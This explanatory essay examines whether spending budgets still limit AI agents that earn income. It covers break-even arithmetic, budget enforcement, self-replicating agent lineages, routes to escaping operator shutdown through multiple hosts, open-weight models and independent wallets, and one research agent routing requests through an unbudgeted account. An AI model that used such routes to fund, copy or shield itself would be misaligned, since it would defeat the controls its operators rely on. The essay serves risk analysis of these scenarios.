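# Self-funding AI agents and the limits of spending budgets

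## How a spending budget limits an AI agent, and what income changes

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so that it can take many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. Each step uses money, credits or tokens, so the agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it) often sets a budget, which is a fixed amount the agent may use. A budget protects the operator from large bills and is also a crude safety measure, because the agent cannot take another step once the budget runs out.

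Some agents can also earn money through freelance work, trading, crypto tokens or fraud. Once an agent has income, its starting budget no longer determines how much it can spend. If its expected income covers its running costs, the agent is self-funding, and it is unclear what the original budget still limits. Most of the disagreement starts from this comparison of income and costs.

### What an agent costs to run

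Most of an agent's bill usually comes from model calls. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word, with separate prices for the input a model reads and the output it writes. An agent rereads its whole history (instructions, files and earlier results) at nearly every step, so the input piles up. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured eight models on 500 software-repair tasks in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* and found that input drives the cost, even though providers steeply discount text that the model has recently read.

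*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work through an archive of scanned financial records, puts the mean cost of one attempt at $0.62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, $1.56 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.45 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Input accounts for roughly four-fifths of the Opus cost. List prices alone don't reliably show which model will cost more here. Argon's list price for input is half that of Opus, but each Argon attempt cost more because it used about 900,000 undiscounted input tokens, compared with 3,000 for Opus.

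The agent also has to pay fees for outside tools such as search or data services, rent for its server, and charges for moving money. Some of these costs build up while the agent does nothing useful. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six always-on agents on fixed monthly budgets and counted an agent as dead when its budget ran out. An early setting woke one agent every five minutes, at a few cents each time, and the agent used most of its daily budget on dozens of overnight wake-ups in which it just went back to sleep.

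Failed runs also use up the budget, because providers charge for tokens whether or not the agent finishes the job. Bai and colleagues found that one run of a task can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. Agents that fail don't tend to do so early, when they have spent little. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect agents to tools, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, more than twice the 81,510 used by the median completed run.

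Each retry of a failed task is worse value than the last. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used recorded runs of one coding agent on 500 tasks to calculate what an operator would pay under different limits on attempts. With one attempt per task, the agent completed 59.7 percent, at about $0.70 per completed task. With up to four, it completed 70.0 percent, at $1.32. The later successes cost far more than that average, at about $3.02 for each extra completion on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. Easy tasks succeed early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. An agent that supports itself on jobs paying $5 each should therefore stop after two attempts. The model dates from August 2025 and the dollar amounts will have changed, but the pattern should hold wherever tasks differ in difficulty and the agent learns nothing from its failed attempts.

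### How a closed budget works

A budget is closed if money only leaves it. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a closed budget in an environment where an AI agent does machine-learning research. The agent tries to raise another model's test scores by training that model or rewriting the program around it. It runs in a small container with no graphics processors, so anything expensive has to go through five services, which handle training, running the trained model, access to stronger models, evaluation, and extra computing. In the main experiments, each run had $500 to spend on these services.

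When the agent calls a service, the service checks with a shared authorization service whether the run has permission for the call and whether any budget remains. If so, it does the work and then reports the cost, which is recorded in an itemised ledger. Once the $500 is spent, the agent can't do anything else that costs money, and any training run in progress stops. The agent can look up its balance at any time, so deciding what to spend on becomes part of the task.

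The agent's balance only goes down, because the platform holds the accounts with the outside providers and none of the five services pays the agent anything. Most agents spent well under the limit. Over five runs with a combined allowance of $2,500, total spending per agent ranged from about $162 to about $2,084. A closed budget covers only the spending that passes through the services that check it. The $500 excludes the research agent's own model calls, which Meng and colleagues paid for separately, and in one run the agent found that it could send extra requests through that separate account.

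Even inside those services, a check before each call can't strictly enforce a budget, because the exact cost of a model call isn't known until it finishes. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that when an expensive call overshoots the limit, such a check can only block the next one. In one of their trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. A stricter method is to set aside a high estimate of the cost before the call and refund the difference afterwards. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, built a tool that does this. Its default estimator set aside four to six times what the calls cost, and the operator can't use the excess until it is refunded.

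Many operators have had no working limit. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up more cost than their operators intended. The cases come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and left a bill of $47,000. These are bookkeeping failures that can happen even when agents have no income, and better software can fix them. Income, however, loosens the limit even when the bookkeeping is perfect.

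### What income does to the arithmetic

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, a proposal for a currency tied to the price of computing, write the accounts of an agent in one line: the next balance is the current balance plus revenue minus operating cost. Start from a sum B, add up that line over any number of days, and the balance equals B plus everything earned minus everything spent. If the agent cannot borrow, the balance never falls below zero, and so

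total spent ≤ B + total earned.

An agent with no income has an ordinary budget, B, and cannot spend more than that in total. Each dollar an agent earns raises this limit by a dollar.

Suppose the agent costs c dollars a day to run and earns r dollars a day. Its balance shrinks by c − r each day, so as long as r is smaller than c the money lasts

B / (c − r) days.

Over that time it spends c dollars a day, which comes to B / (1 − r/c) in all. An agent that covers 80 percent of its costs will spend five times its budget before it stops. For a budget of $100 and a running cost of $5 a day:

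| Income per day | Days until the money runs out | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | $100 |
| $2.50 | 40 | $200 |
| $4.00 | 100 | $500 |
| $4.90 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| $5.00 or more | no fixed end | no fixed total |

Earning half its costs only doubles how long an agent can run on its budget, but earning the last ten cents a day it needs to break even lets it run with no fixed end date. Cheaper computing has the same effect as higher income. If the agent earns $4 a day and its daily costs fall from $5 to $4, its end date disappears even though its income hasn't changed. An operator who set the budget using last year's prices may not notice that the agent no longer has an end date.

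Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the break-even point in a more detailed form, as the threshold between the first and second of four levels of independence from human sponsors:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over some chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over the ways that period might go. C_op is the total operating cost over the same period, with these parts:

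- C_inf, the cost of inference: model calls, or the processors to run a model directly.
- C_tool, the cost of outside tools and paid interfaces.
- C_cloud, the rent for servers and storage.
- C_tx, the fees on cryptocurrency transactions.
- C_retry, the calls and fees wasted on failures and repeated attempts.

The wasted calls are also model calls and tool fees, so anyone using the formula has to be careful to count them only once. The retry term is also hard to estimate in advance. Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use before starting a task, and the models consistently guessed too low. This suggests that an agent using such predictions to choose jobs would accept some that lose money.

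An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money, because bills can fall due before income arrives. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated online business for a year, revenue is held in escrow for nine days, and withdrawing it takes more time. No run had cash from sales before day 15, and two of the 90 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had settled. The agent in the table would also run out of money, on day 20, if its customers paid three weeks late, however much it sold.

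An agent that makes a profit on average can still run out of money through bad luck, and a smaller starting budget makes this more likely. If an agent nets $1 a day on average, with independent daily results that typically vary by $10 either way, the standard random-walk approximation gives it about a 14 percent chance of ever hitting zero if it starts with $100, and about 67 percent if it starts with $20. Qu and colleagues allow for this when they describe an agent that keeps reserves against variance and failures. The starting budget is a weak limit, though, because an agent that survives its first months has probably built up reserves and is then much less likely to run out.

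### Three things called a budget

"Budget" can mean at least three limits, and income affects them differently. A balance is the money the agent has left, including anything it has earned. A gross spending limit caps all money paid out, and income does not raise it. A computing quota caps the amount of work, measured in tokens, model calls or hours of processor time, whatever the price.

Suppose an operator gives an agent $100, and the agent spends $70 and earns $40. If the budget is a balance, the agent can spend another $70. If it is a limit on gross spending, the agent can spend only another $30, because its earnings don't raise the limit. If the operator instead limits the agent to ten million tokens, the $40 doesn't let it use more, unless it can buy tokens somewhere the operator doesn't count them.

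In RSIGym, the $500 is both a balance and a limit on gross spending. Both allow the same spending while the agent has no income, so the operator of a closed system never has to choose between them and may find out which one the software enforces only when the agent receives its first payment.

A balance and a quota limit an agent differently even if it has no income. Li and colleagues note that the same balance buys different amounts of computing as prices change. If prices halve, a $100 budget permits twice the work, which may matter more to an operator worried about what the agent does than to one worried about the bill. Ye and Tan combine several limits, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of external cost, and the agent stops when it reaches any of them. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on security when agents delegate to other agents, caps compute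 cost and also such things as irreversible actions. It fixes these limits at the start of the session, and the agent cannot negotiate them. Of all these limits, income would relax only a dollar limit kept as a balance.

### Budgets divided among subagents

Agents often start other agents, called subagents, and give each a share of the work and the budget. Ye and Tan require that the subagents' shares add up to no more than the parent's budget. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent as a reserve, and unused shares return to a common pool. In their test on 50 research topics, with three agents per topic, the allocations never exceeded this limit.

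*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, takes a subagent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also debits each of the subagent's payments from the parent. This keeps a whole tree of agents within the root agent's limit. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves the same property. The software keeps an agent with no subagents within its budget. A parent's budget must cover its own costs plus its subagents' budgets, so if each subagent's branch stays within its share, the parent's branch stays within budget too. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the root, so the whole tree costs no more than the root's budget. The argument relies on a shared counter that only goes down.

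A spending counter is hard to get right when many agents spend at once. If two subagents both read "$10 left" before either has paid, both may spend it. Khan found this problem in 11 catalogued cases and reproduced it. Agents overspent in all 30 runs with a counter that lacked proper locking, and in none with a properly locked one.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a subtler failure. A coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes that A has failed and refunds its apparently unspent share. B spends the refund, and then A's payment goes through. The workers have now made three payments when only two were allowed, even though the shares added up at every step. Zhu and Wang propose keeping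 the money reserved until there is proof of what happened to the payment. In their ledger, the credits that are available, in transit, reserved, held back as uncertain, spent or written off must always add up to the amount originally issued, and agents cannot create credit.

All of these schemes assume that money enters only at the top. The shares of a divided budget limit what the whole group spends only if no subagent has income that it can spend by itself. Suppose a parent with $100 splits it evenly among four subagents, and one of them earns $60 into a wallet that only it controls. That subagent can now spend $85 and the whole group $160, while the parent's ledger still shows four shares of $25. The subagent could also use the extra $60 to start subagents of its own, which wouldn't appear in the ledger either. The limit still holds if the earnings go to the operator, who decides whether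 to issue them as new credit.

### Where opinions divide

Three views follow from this arithmetic. The first is that income turns the budget into starting capital, which no longer limits an agent once it is past break-even. The second is that budgets still bind because other controls remain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but does not stop an operator from shutting down the servers the agent runs on. The third is that limiting the balance is a mistake and operators should cap spending instead. Supporters of these views disagree about whether agents can earn more than they cost, whether an agent with money can buy computing outside its operator's control, and whether anyone can enforce a spending cap on money that the operator never held.

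## The view that income turns a budget into starting capital

People who hold this view compare an agent's budget to the money a founder puts into a new business, which covers expenses until sales revenue can. If the agent can also spend its surplus on more machines and run copies of itself on them, the original budget doesn't limit how long the operation lasts or how large it grows.

Some people who hold this view welcome self-funding agents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes blockchain-based markets in which agents would be economic peers of humans, with their own wallets and with identities that don't depend on any human operator. Safety researchers had already described much the same thing as a danger. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) came from the group now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to the paper, an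 AI system that could replicate and adapt by itself would have to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use money or other resources to get more computing power.

A system can meet METR's definition without escaping from its developer or stealing its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), because METR wanted a test that would still bound the risk if somebody else leaked or stole them. METR worried that even fairly simple harms would become serious if a large population of copies committed them. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) goes further and argues that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, since it helps an agent acquire the resources it needs to copy itself.

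### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. Their break-even condition marks the step from the first of four levels to the second.

At level 1, a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials. At level 2, the agent holds and spends its own money and is expected to cover its costs. It still runs on a server or through an account tied to somebody's identity, so whoever controls the server or account can switch it off, however much money it has.

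A level 3 agent treats any one machine as disposable. It rents a new server, copies over its keys, policies and memory, and carries on there without human help. Shutting down a machine then stops one copy, and the lineage (the agent together with all its copies) survives as long as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online and λ_takedown is the rate at which anyone removes them. A level 4 agent can also rewrite its strategies, tools and code when a platform changes its rules or a way of making money dries up. It tests each change before using it and goes back to the old version if results get worse. Qu and colleagues call the outcome "launch-and-detach", because the agent keeps running whatever its developer later wants.

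All of this could happen without an agent turning against its developer. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that keep the goal they started with, such as staying in operation or making money, and change only how they pursue it. An agent told to "make money" could reach level 4 by following that instruction.

Income alone takes an agent only to level 2, where the budget has become starting capital but the off switch still works. The stronger claim, that money makes an agent hard to stop, depends on level 3. Qu and colleagues think the parts needed for level 3 already exist, including wallets controlled by whoever holds the secret key, services that sell model calls and servers for cryptocurrency, and ordinary tools for installing software on a remote machine. But they concede that agents' small errors still build up over long jobs, and that agents can break things that used to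 work when they try to improve themselves.

### How fast copies could multiply

Suppose a new copy costs K dollars, including its server and whatever money it needs to start with, and each copy has a surplus of s dollars a day after paying its running costs. If the copies reinvest everything, N of them have sN dollars a day to spend, which buys sN/K new copies. The number grows in proportion to itself, so

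N(t) = N(0) · e^(st/K)

and it doubles every K ln 2 / s days, or about 0.69 K/s. With K = $200 and s = $2, that is about 69 days.

This formula assumes that there are already many copies and that they pool their money. A lone agent has to save for 100 days to buy its first copy. If each agent then saves up its own $200, the number of agents doubles every 100 days and reaches eight after a year. If they pool their savings, two agents can buy a third in 50 days and three can buy a fourth in 33, which makes 22 agents after a year.

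The result is very sensitive to the surplus, which is a small difference between revenue and running cost. If a copy costs $5 a day to run, a surplus of $2 means revenue of $7. If revenue drops by 20 percent, to $5.60, the surplus drops to $0.60 and doubling takes 231 days instead of 69. If revenue drops by 30 percent, every copy loses money and the population shrinks.

Takedowns matter just as much. In the example, each copy pays for new copies at a rate of s/K, or 1 percent a day, so the condition for survival fails if more than 1 percent of the copies are removed each day. This means a copy has to last, on average, longer than the 100 days it takes to earn back its price. Removing half a percent a day would only slow the growth, raising the doubling time from 69 days to 139.

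The formula also holds s fixed regardless of the number of copies, but s will eventually fall if they all sell the same work to the same customers. If those customers spend $500 a day in total and each copy costs $5 a day to run, 100 copies will use up all the income and none will have a surplus. The lineage then has to find other work to keep growing, so rapid large-scale growth probably requires level 4 adaptability as well as level 3 copying. It also requires someone willing to sell the lineage computing power.

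### A simulation of servers that copy themselves

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built software that follows this pattern. Each server shares freely licensed videos, holds a Bitcoin wallet and pays its own rent of €3.27 a day. There is no language model involved. Every twelve hours the server works through a short list of rules:

- If less than two days of rent remain, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest server it can find and waits to expire.
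- If less than 30 days remain, it buys more time.
- If it can pay for a new server and still have enough for about 90 days of its own rent, it starts one and gives it 40 percent of the Bitcoin it has left.

They ran this code against a private copy of the Bitcoin network and a mock-up of the server rental company. In one run, the first server had €10,000 and no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last of them expired on day 153. At €3.27 per server per day, the money paid for 3,061 server-days in total, however the servers divided it, so copying only made the fleet use up the budget sooner.

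In the other run, the first server had about €1,000 and 90 days of prepaid rent, but the fleet also received income. It started 268 servers, lost 190, and was still running when the computer hosting the simulation crashed after 510 simulated days. By then it had spent €89,082 on servers, so the starting sum was almost useless for predicting how much the fleet would spend.

The weak point is the income, which Dogariu and Pouwelse supplied themselves at ten times the rent, partly because their simulated network lost about half of the payments. They state that the run tests the copying mechanism, not whether such a fleet could cover its costs. Real customers would have to pay about €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times the price of commercial storage. Also, nobody in the simulation tried to take servers down.

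An agent that keeps a small reserve is more likely to run out of money, but the income run suggests that its lineage can survive even if most of its members go broke. About 160 of the 270 servers in that run lasted fewer than 80 days, and a small number of rich ones kept the fleet going. Dogariu and Pouwelse also let the required reserve vary slightly from parent to child. While income flowed, servers with smaller reserves copied themselves about 50 percent more often than those with larger ones, which survived no better when income paused. The pauses were short, so longer ones might have favoured larger reserves. Still, a designer who counts on agents to limit themselves by saving should expect the ones that save least to leave the most copies.

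### Who holds the copies' money

Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the copies' wallets. With independent wallets, each copy keeps everything it earns, and the developer neither controls the money nor profits from it. With a shared wallet, the copies pay into and draw from one account that the developer set up. The developer profits and can restrain the copies by withdrawing the funds. In the taxed version, each copy has a private wallet for its own costs and a second one that it shares with the developer. When its private balance passes a set threshold, it pays part of the surplus into the shared wallet. The developer profits but can't cut off a copy's funds by emptying the shared wallet.

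The choice also affects growth. The table uses the same $200 price and $2 surplus as before, with a tax of half the surplus:

| Arrangement | What the developer keeps | Days for the copies to double |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Nothing | 100 |
| Shared wallet, no withdrawals | The profit and the power to cut off funds | About 69, once there are many copies |
| Taxed wallets | Part of the profit | 200 |

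The shared wallet is the fastest of the three and the only one that still has something like a budget, since the developer can take the balance away. Qu and colleagues expect shared and taxed wallets to appear before fully independent ones because developers profit from the first two.

A developer who gives up the money may keep control in other ways. In the fleet that Dogariu and Pouwelse built, every server checks a code repository once a minute and runs any update it finds. Anyone who can publish to that repository can change or stop the whole fleet, regardless of who holds the Bitcoin.

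### Human owners may get there first

An agent that can cover its own costs can probably earn slightly more, and a person can keep the difference. Human owners will therefore likely run self-funding agents before any agent runs without an owner.

A company that sells work done by agents might use its income to rent more computing, let the agents learn from its records of which jobs paid well, and hand them the tedious work of setting up servers. The agents would then earn money, copy themselves and adapt, but the company would still hold the accounts and could shut down any copy that misbehaved.

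An agent with no owner would have to compete with companies like this for the same jobs and machines. That competition should push the price of the work down, or the cost of computing up, until little surplus is left. The agent would then have to take work that companies refuse, such as fraud, or find computing it doesn't have to pay for.

Unlike an ownerless agent, a company is answerable to the law, which is some comfort. But every step the company took was an ordinary business decision, and it's hard to say which one anybody should have objected to. Along the way, the budget stops limiting spending, because the owner will keep raising it as long as each extra dollar spent brings back more than a dollar.

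In cases in between, a person collects the profit but has no real control. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a scenario that branches off from the earlier forecast *AI 2027*, describes people sending out agents with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. The agents spend most of their income on more computing and pay some of it into their owners' anonymous accounts. In the scenario, these agents make up 70 percent of all AI systems running outside human control.

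In the scenario, the first wave appears in mid-2026 and there are about 100,000 instances by that November. Unless people keep launching new ones, the agents would have to double in number about every 23 days to grow from 1,000 to 100,000 in five months, three times as fast as in the $200 example. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues still wrote of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents. The scenario helps show why a person might launch such an agent, but it isn't evidence that the agents could cover their own costs.

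### Whether anyone would build one, and whether it would matter

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform should earn more in the long run, because much of the risk to a working agent comes from platforms, which suspend accounts, slow down access and change their policies. This is their reply to the objection that a developer who wants to make money has an obvious reason not to build an agent that nobody controls.

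That is a good reason to want an agent that is independent of platforms, but a weak reason to want one that is independent of its developer. A shared or taxed wallet gives the developer independence from platforms without making the agent independent of the developer. Their other reply is a better argument for independent wallets. Some people will release an agent as an open-ended experiment and won't mind losing the profit. They point out that Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free software project all began as experiments, not as ways to make money.

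They make similar replies to other doubts. If agents can't earn a steady income, it may be enough to profit in one narrow field, or only some of the time. (Profiting only some of the time works only if the agent costs very little to run while idle, or has saved enough to cover the gap.) If cloud providers and governments clamp down, that will affect how common these agents are, but some will exist anyway. Legal liability will deter developers who follow the law, but not anonymous ones. In each reply they concede that self-sovereign agents may be rare, so their argument depends heavily on whether rare ones matter.

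Qu and colleagues argue that a system that funds itself, copies itself and resists shutdown can have effects out of proportion to its numbers. They cite early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains as precedents, all of which looked marginal at first. The comparison with malware is weaker than it seems, because malware runs on other people's machines without paying. A new copy of it costs almost nothing and can spread very quickly, while a self-funding agent has to earn the price of each copy, which takes more than three months in the $200 example.

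Agents in hiding would also have far less computing power than the large AI companies, and agents that people deployed on purpose, some with access to sensitive systems, would probably greatly outnumber them. Someone who worries about AI in general could reasonably worry about the deployed agents first.

The rarity of agents that earn more than they spend is less reassuring to an operator who has to limit one particular agent, because that agent may turn a profit even if no other does.

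## The view that budgets still bind because other controls remain

A profitable agent still stops if somebody switches off the machine it runs on. People who hold the second view think money is seldom what keeps an agent running, so when a budget no longer limits an agent, the operator still has other ways to do so. There is also an economic case for this view, since customers have only so much to spend on agents' work and an agent with a small starting sum may go broke before its profits build up.

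### What an agent needs besides money

A working agent needs a running program, a machine, a model, a way to send and receive payments, and a place to find customers. Different parties usually control these, and losing any one of them stops the agent. The operator can end the program, the hosting company can close the server, the model's provider can cancel the account, a payment company can refuse a transfer, and a freelance marketplace can ban the seller. If each of the five has a 1 percent chance of failing in any month (a made-up figure), the agent has only about a 55 percent chance of lasting a year, however much money it holds.

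A wallet doesn't change most of these controls. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* traces the confusion to two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers use the word for a system that acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers use it for a program that outsiders can't tamper with, censor or shut down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily any execution autonomy. A wallet adds to neither, because it only automates payment, which conventional payment systems can also do.

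An agent may well stop running before its money runs out. If the host closes the server, the coins stay in the wallet, but nothing is left running to spend them unless another copy of the agent has the key. Qu and colleagues concede this about their level 2 agents, even though they think self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term.

A wallet weakens one control, the need for a bank's approval. The survey acknowledges that a blockchain can process an agent's payments on the same terms as anyone else's, without a bank agreeing to them. But the companies that issue the main dollar-pegged tokens can still freeze those tokens.

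An agent may also be capable of something without being in a position to do it. A model may know how to rent a server and install itself there, but it needs a company that will accept it as a customer. Money helps only if someone is willing to sell. In Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, a French news report, Sigil Wen, a developer of self-funding agents, similarly says that the bottleneck is now permission rather than intelligence, because the internet assumes that its users are human. He regards this as a fault and is building tools to get around it.

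I think the weak point of the argument is that these controls work differently from a budget.

A budget stops an agent automatically, whereas the other controls require someone to notice a problem and act. In Ye and Tan's $47,000 case, the operator could presumably have stopped the two agents on any of the eleven days. A profitable agent also gives its operator a reason to leave it running. And if the agent rents a second server with its own income, the power to shut that server down belongs to a hosting company that doesn't know about the operator's $100 limit and is earning money from the agent. These controls can stop a harmful agent, but they don't limit its spending to a set amount.

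### Buterin's two objections

In February 2026 Wen announced the Automaton, which he called the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, publicly objected. Only one of his two claims is relevant to budgets.

One argument for this view is that such agents aren't independent. According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, Buterin pointed out that the Automaton relies on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic, so "self-sovereign" is the wrong description. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* makes the general point that a wallet can't decentralise an agent if its model is still trained and hosted centrally.

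Buterin also argues that people shouldn't want agents like this at all. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his warning against "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI. He thinks a longer distance currently produces low-quality output that solves nobody's problems, and that it raises the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. He made a similar argument in January 2025, when he contrasted independent, self-replicating AI with tools that extend a person's own mind.

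The claim about dependence is factual, and a developer could make it false by changing the model and the host. The claim about undesirability would still stand, and would probably matter more.

Buterin can be cited in support of the off switch, but he counts the dependence on central companies as a fault. He accused Wen of encouraging people to ignore it, an attitude he says Ethereum is at war with. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he has argued for broader access to open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download. Broader access would give people more freedom from the large AI companies, but it would also leave those companies less able to cut off a runaway agent.

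### Several hosts and downloadable models

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent can spread its operation across providers and countries, so that no single company or government can shut it down.

Suppose the agent with five needs has two suppliers for each and can replace a lost one within the month. It then stops only when both suppliers of the same thing fail in the same month. If failures are independent, its chance of lasting a year rises from 55 percent to more than 99 percent. But copies of one agent tend to behave alike, so whatever gets one copy banned for spam will probably get the others banned too. If half of all failures hit both suppliers at once, the chance of lasting a year drops to about 74 percent.

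The agent also has to get onto the second machine. According to the survey, models can already copy themselves on the machine where they are running, but they cannot yet replicate onto outside infrastructure from start to finish, and identity checks are a particular obstacle. The survey bases this on *RepliBench*, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, so current models may do better. A person could also set up the accounts in advance, so that the agent would only need to keep paying for them.

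Open-weight models are a better answer to Buterin's factual claim. An agent that runs a downloaded model has no account for OpenAI or Anthropic to close. It still needs processors, but it could rent them through a network where private owners hire out their hardware. According to the survey, small jobs, including running a model, should be cheaper there than on a conventional cloud, but nobody has compared them systematically. Any one owner can still shut off the machine, and the agent then has to find another owner. The drawback is that an agent renting a processor by the hour also pays for idle time, while an agent buying model calls pays only for the calls it makes.

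The off switch works well against an agent on one host but is much less effective once the agent can move. The survey warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents" and leaves open how anyone would detect them and shut them down on infrastructure where no single party has the authority to intervene. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, making fully automated participation more costly, and checking for humans in sensitive places. These measures could slow a population of agents, but they wouldn't help an operator enforce a limit on a single agent.

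### How many agents a market can support

The economic case doesn't depend on anybody's vigilance. If customers in a market pay R dollars a day in total and each copy of an agent costs c dollars a day to run, the number of copies N that can live on that market is at most

N ≤ R / c.

At $5 a day per copy, a market worth $1,000 a day can support 200 copies, twice as many as the $500 market in the earlier example.

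Growth would stop sooner, because the population has to replace the copies it loses. Suppose a new copy costs $200 and 1 percent of the copies disappear each day. Each surviving copy then has to set aside $2 a day for replacements, which raises its cost to $7 a day, and the market supports only 142 copies.

Costs may also be higher than $5. Qu and colleagues mention a system with a reported operating cost of about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day if it runs continuously. At that cost, the same market would support 41 copies. Cheaper computing raises the number only if customers keep paying as much as before. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to push down pay for standardised digital work, especially remote programming, because they can work continuously and copy themselves cheaply. If costs and total payments both fall by half, the market supports the same number of copies.

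The best reply is that agents can enter many markets. Five markets of this size would support 1,000 copies, and lower prices might bring in customers who couldn't previously afford the work. If halving the price makes customers buy three times as much, their total spending rises by half, and so does the number of copies it can support. But an agent has to learn each new market, and other sellers will be entering the same markets.

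Crowding is a good argument against unlimited growth, but it does little to show that the budget still limits spending. Two hundred copies at $5 a day each spend $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If they all descend from one agent that started with $100, the eventual limit on their spending is what customers will pay, which the operator does not control. Crowding also does not restrain a single agent, which needs only $5 of the $1,000 a day.

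### The chance of going broke

The earlier random-walk figures come from a formula for the chance that a profitable agent goes broke through bad luck, given its starting sum. Suppose the agent's surplus averages m dollars a day with a standard deviation of d dollars, and each day's result is independent of the last. To go broke from $200, the agent must first lose $100 and then another $100. The second loss is as likely as the first, because the odds don't depend on the balance, so the chance of ruin from $200 is the square of the chance from $100. The same reasoning works for any sums, so the chance has the form e^(−kB), where B is the starting sum and k is a constant.

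To find k, choose it so that the quantity e^(−k × balance) stays the same on average from one day to the next. It starts at e^(−kB), and it ends near 1 if the agent goes broke or near 0 if the agent grows rich, so its average is the chance of going broke. For normally distributed results, one day multiplies the average by e^(−km + k²d²/2), which equals 1 when k = 2m/d². This gives

chance of ever going broke ≈ e^(−2mB/d²).

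With a standard deviation of $20, the results are:

| Starting sum | Average surplus of $1 a day | Average surplus of $2 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 90% | 82% |
| $100 | 61% | 37% |
| $250 | 29% | 8% |
| $500 | 8% | 0.7% |

Doubling the surplus reduces an agent's risk of going broke as much as doubling the starting sum does, and halving the day-to-day variation reduces it as much as quadrupling the starting sum. Among agents that start with $100 and run a surplus of $1 a day, about half of those that ever go broke do so in the first five weeks.

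Crowding makes going broke more likely because it reduces each copy's surplus. In the $1,000 market, 100 copies would each have a surplus of $5 a day, and a newcomer with $100 would have an 8 percent chance of going broke. With 160 copies the chance is 54 percent, and with 190 it is 88 percent. Copies that fail leave more work for the rest, so the population would probably settle below 200, with newcomers failing continually.

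This offers an operator limited reassurance, because a 61 percent chance of ruin leaves a 39 percent chance that the agent never runs out of money, in which case the budget sets no limit. Anyone who can launch several agents can also get around the risk. If ten agents start with $100 each and their luck is independent, the chance that all ten go broke is 0.7 percent, the same as for one agent with $1,000, and about four should survive. Agents that share a model and a marketplace will take some of their losses at the same time, so the real chance of losing all ten is higher, but small budgets are still poor protection against someone who can fund many agents.

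### Narrow and occasional profits

Qu and colleagues argue that a narrow field can be enough for one agent, but that field can also disappear. They note that profit opportunities decay, and that most existing crypto agents depend on a single source of income, which leaves them exposed when a platform changes its policy. The ruin formula assumes that the surplus lasts forever, so it understates the risk of ruin for an agent like this.

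However, even a temporary profit can let an agent spend far more than its original budget. Suppose an agent starts with $100, costs $5 a day to run and earns $6 a day for 200 days, after which its market disappears. It then has $300, enough for another 60 days. The agent does eventually stop, but only after spending $1,300.

An agent that profits only occasionally has very little money to cover its costs between jobs. If it makes a surplus of $2 a day for one week in every ten, it has $14 for the other 63 days, or about 22 cents a day. The servers in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation cost €3.27 a day, so an agent paying that much would have to give up its machine between jobs. It would then need a cheap outside service to restart it when work appeared, and the operator of that service could refuse.

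## The view that limits should apply to spending, not to the balance

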